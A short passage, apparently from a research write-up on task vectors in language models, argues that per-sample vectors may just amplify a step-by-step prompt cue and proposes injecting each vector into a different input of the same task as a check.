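A vector computed from the whole prompt may also mostly repeat what the prompt already contains. The per-sample vectors for speech came from adding a cue to reason in steps, so injecting them may simply emphasize the cue more. That can be useful, but it is weak evidence of a task direction that carries over, because the method extracts a new vector every time. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query partly to avoid this problem. A similar check here would be to inject each vector into a different input for the same task. If accuracy stayed the same, the part specific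 to the original input would be unnecessary, and a fixed vector might be enough.
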